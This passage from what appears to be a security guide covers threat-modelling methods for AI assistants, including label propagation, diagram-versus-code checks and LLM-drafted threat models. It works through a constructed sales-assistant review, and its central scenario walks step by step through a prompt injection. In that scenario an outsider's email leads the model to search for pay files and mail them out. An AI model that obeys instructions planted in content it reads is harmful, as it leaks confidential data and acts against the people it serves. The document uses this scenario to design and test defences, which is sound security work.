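When an element is a language model, each source that flows into it needs its own *pin*, the point where a flow enters an element. xDECAF treats several flows into one pin as alternatives, so if the designer connects Northgate's contract and Northgate's email to the same pin, the analysis never considers a context that contains both.

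The forwarding rule can also give the wrong result. Boltz and colleagues define it as passing on all incoming labels together, which works for a label like Confidential but not for lists of permitted roles. Suppose only human resources may read the pay file, but both human resources and sales may read the price list. The combined list would let a salesperson read a summary of both files. In their role-based cases, Seifermann and colleagues kept only the roles that all the inputs share, and a designer should write the same rule for the model.

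An AI assistant's data flow contains a loop because tool results return to the context. Rules in xDECAF can remove labels as well as add them, so applying the rules repeatedly might never produce a stable set of labels. xDECAF uses heuristics to resolve loops instead. Before relying on the result, a reviewer could add a known leak that passes through the loop and check whether the analysis reports it.

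xDECAF comes with 26 example models of between 7 and 923 elements. An analysis takes no more than a minute even for the most complex, so a company could run one after every design change.

The best outside test used 132 diagrams of open-source applications, including versions that other researchers had repaired by hand. The analysis gave the expected result for 115 of them. A manual inspection traced the other 17, about one in eight, to mistakes in the hand-made versions. In separate work, combining xDECAF with a check of the source code uncovered an encryption-related vulnerability in open-source software for charging electric vehicles.

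### Comparing the diagram with the code

The analysis holds only as far as the diagram matches the real system, and design diagrams go out of date. Tuma, Peldszus and colleagues (2022), in *Checking security compliance between models and code*, cite a survey in which only 26% of open-source projects had ever updated their design files. They built a tool that compares a SecDFD with a Java program.

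The tool first has to work out which code belongs to which element. It compares the words in their names, so a process called "Get Passwords" matches a method called "getPassword". It then narrows the matches by the types of data that go in and out. The user accepts or rejects the suggestions and adds some by hand, and the tool tries again. The comparison has three possible outcomes:

- *Convergence*: the code does what the diagram shows.
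- *Absence*: the diagram shows something that the code doesn't do.
- *Divergence*: the code does something that the diagram doesn't show.

In the sales assistant, an absence might be a permission check that the index never performs, and a divergence might be a debugging log that stores the full text of every context. Divergences are especially important because label propagation can't follow a data flow that is missing from the diagram.

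Tuma and colleagues tested the matching on five Java projects. On average, 50.5% of the suggestions were correct in the first round and 87.2% in the last, by which time the tool had found 92% of the correct matches.

They then tested the security checks on two of the projects by adding steps to the diagrams that the code didn't contain. The tool caught 189 of 200 false encryption and decryption steps and raised no false alarms. It missed the other 11 because one project uses the same function to encrypt and decrypt.

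It did worse with false copy and join steps, catching 152 of 232 (65.5%) with a precision of 79.6%. For one program's diagram it caught only one of 15, partly because that program stores many kinds of data as plain text, so data types did little to distinguish a secret from anything else. An AI assistant also handles most of its data as text, so the tool would probably do poorly there.

The diagram was more useful for improving an existing code scanner. After the researchers used it to specify which data was secret and where it was allowed to go, the scanner's false alarms fell by 62% on one project and 30% on the other. They believed both projects were free of leaks and counted every alarm as false, so the test can't show whether the scanner would now miss a real leak.

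Much of an AI assistant's diagram describes settings, such as which account the index uses and which tools are available, rather than code. A fairly simple script could compare these settings with the diagram. The declared permissions in GitLost looked harmless, so to find a broad token like the one used there, the script would have to check the credentials actually in use. Links from the diagram to each setting, like the code links that Schneider and colleagues gave their students, would make the script easier to write.

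### Threat models as text files

Companies can run these checks more often if they keep the threat model as a text file. Developers can store it beside the code, and a reviewer can see which flow or control a proposed change affects.

One such format appears in grokify's *Boundary Types*, documentation that a developer publishes on GitHub. Each trust boundary is a short record with an identifier, a name and a type. The record can also specify which larger boundary it sits inside. There are five types:

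| Type | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Browser | The protected area in which a browser runs web pages |
| Localhost | Programs on one machine that trust each other |
| Network | A network zone |
| Cloud | A cloud environment |
| Breached | A boundary that an attacker has broken through |

Only one of the five types is strictly a network type, but three others also describe where something runs. None of the five marks a change of identity, data or privilege.

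In an example from grokify's *Trust Boundaries*, a malicious web page contacts a gateway on the user's machine, the gateway passes commands to an AI agent, and the agent takes data from the stored credentials. The agent and the credentials are in the same box on the diagram, so the most damaging step doesn't cross a boundary.

A company can solve this by adding its own fields. The sales assistant's tool call might look like this:

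```
flow: model to mail tool
label: Internal, Untrusted
boundary: data, privilege
control: none
```

An automatic check could then block any change that adds a flow with "control: none" until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts the risk. The check couldn't verify that a listed control exists, so the file needs the same links to code and settings as the diagram has.

### Threat models drafted by language models

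Drawing and labelling a diagram is slow, and several research groups have tried giving some of the work to AI models. *ASTRIDE* (2025) describes a platform for reviewing AI agents. The platform trains several image-reading models to recognise components, trust boundaries and threats on a diagram.

There is little evidence that such drafts are accurate. In *Auspex* (2025), experts judged threat models that an AI tool had drafted from diagrams of their systems. They mostly agreed that the drafts were good overall and that the individual threats were realistic. This is encouraging about the threats the tool listed, but it is weak evidence that the lists were complete, because experts reading a plausible list may not notice what is missing.

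*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) reports a narrower test of how well language models sort threats into the STRIDE categories. It covered eight models in 52 configurations, including models adapted to cybersecurity or telecommunications. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". In a company's own review, putting a threat in the wrong category is a minor problem compared with failing to mark a boundary.

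A model has to read a diagram correctly to find the trust boundaries in it. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) tested models on questions about what a diagram contains. The strongest models answered many questions well, but accuracy fell steadily as the diagrams gained more elements and connections. The questions weren't about trust boundaries, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has since had several successors.

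Even a low error rate can matter, because a missed arrow may be the one where data leaks. If a model has a 5% chance of missing each arrow, independently of the others, its chance of capturing every arrow in a 40-arrow diagram is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

Another weakness of comparing a draft with an expert's work is that experts miss threats too. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that researchers often use one expert's model as the "golden standard", and proposes checking threat models against applications with known vulnerabilities. That seems fairer, since the vulnerabilities exist whether or not an expert thought of them. It is also harder, because a threat on a design diagram may correspond to several faults in the code or to none.

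For now, a company should treat a drafted threat model as a starting point. Arp and colleagues mention a promising division of labour in which language models do the tedious work of turning written requirements into a first diagram with labels and constraints, and xDECAF then traces the labels with a fixed algorithm to look for potential threats. People still have to compare the draft with the real system and look especially for missing flows.

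### Tools chosen at run time

The biggest limit of label propagation is that it needs a fixed diagram. Seifermann and colleagues' method covers every path through a diagram, but an AI agent chooses its tools as it works, so nobody can draw its exact path in advance.

The company can instead draw every tool the agent is allowed to use, with arrows to and from the model. If the rules never lower labels, one analysis of this diagram covers every order in which the agent might call the tools. An agent with 12 tools can make three calls in 1,728 ways (12³), but none can produce a more restrictive label than the full diagram does.

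This again causes false alarms. If one tool can read pay files and another can send mail, the analysis reports a violation even if no task uses both. The company can avoid many of these alarms by analysing each task's grant separately. For example, a grant only to read unread mail passes the outgoing-mail constraint because it includes no way to send anything. A grant to search published documents and send mail can also pass, provided the task starts with a fresh context and a request that contains only Public data. If a grant passes, every smaller grant within it also passes, so the company only needs to check the largest ones.

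The result applies only to the tools on the diagram. An MCP server can add a tool later, or an existing tool can start sending its data to another service without changing its name. The company should repeat the analysis whenever the tools or their permissions change, and the tool runner should refuse any tool that the last analysis didn't include. Changes inside another company's service are harder to detect, so it is safest to label that service Outside from the start and treat everything the assistant sends to it as having left the company.

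## A review of one assistant from start to finish

The sales assistant has few enough parts for a team to review it by hand. Both the assistant and the review below are constructed examples. The review shows how the method works, but it is not evidence of how much a real team would find.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends setting aside at least two hours for a threat modelling meeting, and says most of the first hour will probably be spent agreeing on how the system works. For the sales assistant, that hour could produce a list of ten flows.

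### The ten flows

| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | Mail server | An email from anyone |
| 2 | Mail server | Assistant | The salesperson's unread messages |
| 3 | Salesperson | Assistant | Her request |
| 4 | Document index | Assistant | The passages that a search finds |
| 5 | Assistant | Model | The context |
| 6 | Model | Assistant | An answer or a tool call |
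| 7 | Assistant | Customer records | A change to a record |
| 8 | Assistant | Mail server | An outgoing message |
| 9 | Mail server | Outsider | The same message, on its way out |
| 10 | Assistant | Salesperson | The answer on her screen |

"Assistant" here means the program around the model. The marking procedure would split that program into a context builder and a tool runner. Keeping them together makes the list shorter, and flow 6 still shows where text becomes an action.

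To keep the network side simple, we assume that the company runs the language model on its own servers and that the salespeople's laptops are in the same network zone as everything else. If the company rented the model from an outside provider, flows 5 and 6 would also leave the zone, and the provider would receive every context.

The list omits the short queries that the assistant sends to get mail or documents, and the customer records that its lookups return. A real review should include the arrow for those records and treat it like flow 2, because a record can contain notes that someone pasted from a customer's email.

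### First pass: the network

Only flows 1 and 9 cross the edge of the zone. The firewall lets outside mail servers connect to the company's mail server on port 25, the standard port for passing mail between servers, and it lets the company's mail server connect to theirs. The company needs both rules to do business by email.

A team that stopped here would record two crossings, each with a working control, and no defects. This pass is still worth doing because it confirms that an outsider can't connect directly to the document index or the customer records. The team can then concentrate on what arrives by mail.

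### Second pass: identity, data and privilege

The team now compares the authority, data labels and privileges at the two ends of each flow. It assumes the worst case, in which the context contains both an outsider's email and a pay file. The network pass missed the five changes in bold.

| Flow | Network pass | What changes between the two ends | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider to mail server | Crosses the edge; firewall allows it | Nothing, since the mailbox already holds Untrusted mail | None |
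| 2. Mail server to assistant | Inside the zone | **An outsider's text enters the context** | Data |
| 3. Salesperson to assistant | Inside the zone | **The service account's authority replaces hers** | Identity, privilege |
| 4. Document index to assistant | Inside the zone | **Pay files arrive under the service account** | Data |
| 5. Assistant to model | Inside the zone | Nothing, since the model gets the context's label | None |
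| 6. Model to assistant | Inside the zone | **Text becomes a call with the service account's privileges** | Data, privilege |
| 7. Assistant to customer records | Inside the zone | Nothing, since the call gained its power at flow 6 | None |
| 8. Assistant to mail server | Inside the zone | Nothing, for the same reason | None |
| 9. Mail server to outsider | Crosses the edge; firewall allows it | Confidential data can reach an outsider | Data |
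| 10. Assistant to salesperson | Inside the zone | **Pay data reaches someone who may not read it** | Data |

None of the five flows in bold crosses the network boundary. Flow 9 crosses it, and in the second pass the team found a concern about that flow that the firewall rule doesn't address.

Three of the five findings stem from one identity problem. The salesperson sees pay data at flow 10 because the index released it at flow 4, and the index released it because it received the service account's login after flow 3. Correcting the identity problem could therefore resolve all three findings. The team should still record them separately, because each needs its own test. For example, if the index received the salesperson's identity but didn't use it, the findings at flows 4 and 10 would remain.

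Microsoft reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. The sales assistant fits that pattern, but it is an invented example and so isn't evidence for it.

### One failure, flow by flow

Suppose an outsider wants to know what the company pays its staff. The failure could go like this:

1. The outsider emails the salesperson, and the firewall lets the message through to the mail server (flow 1).
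2. The next morning, the salesperson asks for a summary of her unread mail. The assistant accepts the request and continues under the service account (flow 3).
3. The assistant fetches the unread messages, including the outsider's (flow 2).
4. It passes the request and the messages to the model (flow 5).
5. The model treats the outsider's text as an instruction and writes a search for pay information (flow 6).
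6. The index returns a pay file, because the service account may read it (flow 4).
7. The context, now Confidential and Untrusted, goes back to the model (flow 5).
8. The model writes a call to the mail tool with the outsider's address in it (flow 6).
9. The assistant hands the message to the mail server (flow 8).
10. The mail server sends it out, and the firewall allows the connection (flow 9).
11. The salesperson reads a summary of her mail, which may look perfectly normal (flow 10).

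Only two of the eleven steps involve the firewall, and it applies its rules correctly both times. The log doesn't help much either, because it shows only the service account. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies describe a similar problem in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one hypothetical scenario, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent's privileges, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's trusted identity.

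### The redesign

The company makes four changes.

*Delegated tokens.* After flow 3, the assistant exchanges the salesperson's sign-in token for a separate short-lived token for each service it needs. Each token names both the salesperson and the assistant. The company also removes the service account's permission to read mail and documents. Otherwise the assistant could fall back on that account whenever a token failed, and the old problem would return unnoticed. The nightly index rebuild runs under a separate account that the assistant can't use.

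Each service checks the token and the current permissions on every call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent that checks a permission at step one and acts at step five relies on a check that may be out of date, and that agent frameworks rarely check again. If the salesperson moves to another team while a long task is running, the next call should fail.

With permission-filtered retrieval, the index searches only the 950 documents she may read. It then confirms that she still has access to each passage before adding it to the context.

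Before the assistant sends mail (flow 8), it uses the combination rule to work out the label of the whole context and checks that label. The check has to happen before sending because the mail server receives only the finished message and has no record of what the model read before writing it.

Her request counts as Internal, so everything the model writes is at least Internal. The company needs fixed rules for routine messages so that she doesn't have to approve every one. One rule lets the assistant send a published document, unaltered, with a standard covering note. Another lets it use a template to send a customer's order total to that customer's registered contact. Any other message to an outside address needs her approval.

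*A task-limited grant.* The company writes the grant from her words alone, before flow 2 brings in any mail, and the tool runner blocks every call outside it. The strictest ceiling would prevent the assistant from changing customer records at all. Suppose the sales team objects and the company makes one exception, letting the assistant update the contact details of a customer she names once she has approved the new value.

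By itself, the label check would have stopped the pay file at step 9, but the file would still have entered the context, and its contents could have turned up in the summary on the salesperson's screen. OpenAI points out that approval before sending doesn't undo a sensitive read or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

In the redesigned system, the outsider's email fails at step 5, because the grant for a summary doesn't cover a search.

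If she had asked the assistant to "answer this morning's mail", the grant would have included searching and sending. The search would then run, but only over her 950 documents, so it couldn't return a correctly filed pay file. If the model found the latest sales figures instead, the label check would hold the message until she approved it. Without her approval, the outsider could get at most a published document.

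### The table again, with costs

| Flow | Finding | Change | Result | A legitimate task it now blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | An outsider's text enters the context | An Untrusted label, and a grant fixed before the assistant reads any mail | Contained | Acting on a customer's request that the salesperson hasn't mentioned |
| 3 | The service account's authority replaces hers | Delegated tokens | Closed | Answering mail overnight, after her token has expired |
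| 4 | Pay files arrive under the service account | Permission-filtered retrieval | Closed if file permissions are right | Working out a regional average she may know from files she may not open |
| 6 | Text becomes a privileged call | Task-limited grant | Closed for calls outside the task | Looking up a customer record halfway through a summary |
| 9 | Confidential data can reach an outsider | Label check | Closed unless a label is wrong or she approves the message | Sending a customer a tailored proposal without her approval |
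| 10 | Pay data reaches someone who may not read it | Permission-filtered retrieval | Closed if file permissions are right | The same regional average |

All these boundaries still exist. The difference is that each now has a control, which the team can name and test.

Flow 2 is contained but not eliminated, because summarising mail from outsiders is part of the assistant's job. Outsiders' text still reaches the model and can influence what the model writes, but that text can no longer add a tool to the task or approve a message.

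The blocked tasks matter because some salespeople will look for another way to do them. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people toward less governed alternatives. A salesperson who can't get a proposal from the company's assistant might paste the contract into a public chatbot, where none of the four changes applies.

Most of the blocked tasks have a workaround. Human resources can publish the regional average as a separate document. An overnight job can run under its own identity, with permission only to send a standard acknowledgement. The salesperson can add a customer record to the grant when a summary needs one.

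Approvals are harder to avoid. Suppose she sends 15 outside messages a day through the assistant and the fixed rules cover ten of them. She then gets 25 approval prompts in a working week, compared with five if the assistant asked only about new addresses. The company should track how often she rejects or edits a draft. If she does neither for three months, either the drafts are very good or she has stopped reading them.

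The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, even the redesigned assistant does too much, since it reads Confidential contracts. Many sales teams would not accept so strict a limit, but the agencies also recommend expanding access in phases, which takes little effort. The company could start with published documents and the salesperson's own mail, then add contracts once the label check has worked for a few months.

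### What the redesign leaves open

The most serious remaining risk is a harmful change that the salesperson is authorized to make. Suppose someone posing as Northgate's buyer emails her a new contact address. She asks the assistant to update the record, sees that the new value matches the email, and approves it. The token is valid and the grant covers the change, so the update goes through.

The next time she asks the assistant to send Northgate its order total, the assistant follows the fixed rule and sends it to the registered contact, who is now the impostor. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they let an outsider choose where the data goes. This fraud also works on companies without an AI assistant, and the usual remedy of phoning the customer on the old number before changing anything still applies. The company could also suspend the order-total rule for two weeks after any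 change of contact.

Wrong labels and permissions are another gap. If someone saves one of the 50 pay files in a shared sales folder, the index will treat it as a document she may read. If the file is also mislabeled Internal, the assistant still can't mail it out without her approval. If it is mislabeled Public, the rule for published documents would let the assistant mail it to anyone. The company can reduce this risk by requiring someone to approve each document before it counts as published, instead of relying on the label.

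The outsider's email can also distort the summary, for example by getting the model to leave out a customer's complaint. This involves no tool call, so neither the grant nor the label check applies. The salesperson should open the original message before doing anything important based on a summary.

Finally, the salesperson herself may be dishonest. Microsoft advises teams to challenge the assumption that all authenticated users have good intentions. If she is about to leave for a competitor, she can ask for a summary of every contract she is allowed to read and get it within minutes. Delegation at least puts her name in the log, and a daily limit on the number of contracts would slow her down.

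The team should write down each remaining risk, who accepted it and why. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), a security firm's guide to updating threat models, recommends recording these decisions in the threat model. If the company later lets the assistant change bank details, a reviewer can see from this record that the company accepted the impostor risk only for contact details.

### When to review again

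The purchasing agent in the Australian scenario had broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the company checked the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents came to rely on it. An attacker then took over a minor tool in its workflow and gained all the agent's privileges.

Published advice differs on which changes should prompt a new review. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, from a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, suggests that threats are unlikely to change if the architecture, processes, data flows and data structures all stay the same. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless meetings, but it can miss a change of identity or privilege. For example, an administrator can give an account access to the pay files without changing any arrow on the diagram.

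arc42, a guide to software architecture, has a better list for an AI assistant: changes in assets, actors, privileges, dependencies, exposure or boundaries. The strictest rule is in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard. It requires threat modelling to address the risks whenever someone adds or updates a setting, at any stage of the system's life.

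The company can rely on the script that compares settings with the diagram, and call a meeting only if an authority, a label or a privilege has changed, since a full meeting for every setting would be impractical. It should also review the whole diagram at a fixed interval in case the script has missed something. OWASP SAMM, a model for rating a company's software security practices, gives once a year as an example.

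When the company adopts a new version of the language model, it should rerun its tests but doesn't need to redraw the diagram. The diagram stays valid because the sales assistant's four controls sit outside the model. However, the new model may write worse summaries or propose broader grants. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests.

Four kinds of change should always lead to a new review:

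| Change | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A tool that posts to the company's website | Flow 6, and what the tool can do together with existing ones |
| New data source | Board papers in the document index | Flows 2 and 4, for labels and permissions |
| New identity | A second account for overnight replies | Flow 3, and everything the account can reach |
| New sub-agent | An agent that researches customers online | Flow 6, and the part of the grant it receives |

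**A new tool** matters mainly for what it can do in combination with the existing ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a file reader and an email sender, which are harmless apart but can leak data together. If the assistant has 12 tools, adding a thirteenth creates 12 new pairs. OWASP SAMM advises beginners to examine only the newly added functions, which keeps the work manageable but could miss all 12 pairs.

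Existing tools can also gain new capabilities. OpenAI notes that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

**A new data source** can also mean an existing source whose contents have become more sensitive. Black Duck, a software security company, lists a rise in data sensitivity among the reasons to revisit a threat model. If the sales team starts keeping customers' bank details in a notes field, flow 7 and the arrow back from the records still look the same, but a leak would do much more harm.

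**A new identity** is the easiest change to overlook because it often needs no new code. Trail of Bits treats a new authentication check or privilege level as a likely sign of a new trust zone. It also asks whether a new path gives anyone privileges, data access or external connections they didn't have before. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging changes of identity and privilege and auditing them regularly. The company can use that log to trigger the review automatically, which is more dependable than expecting an administrator to remember the threat model when adding someone to a group.

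**A new sub-agent** needs its own place on the diagram. Microsoft recommends explicitly defining trust relationships and permissions between agents. But some assistants create sub-agents by themselves, perhaps dozens of times a day, which is too often for a team to review each one. The company can instead review each type of sub-agent once and set its maximum permissions and a time limit. The tool runner can then start any sub-agent that stays within those limits and refuse any that doesn't, such as a customer research agent that requests permission to send mail.
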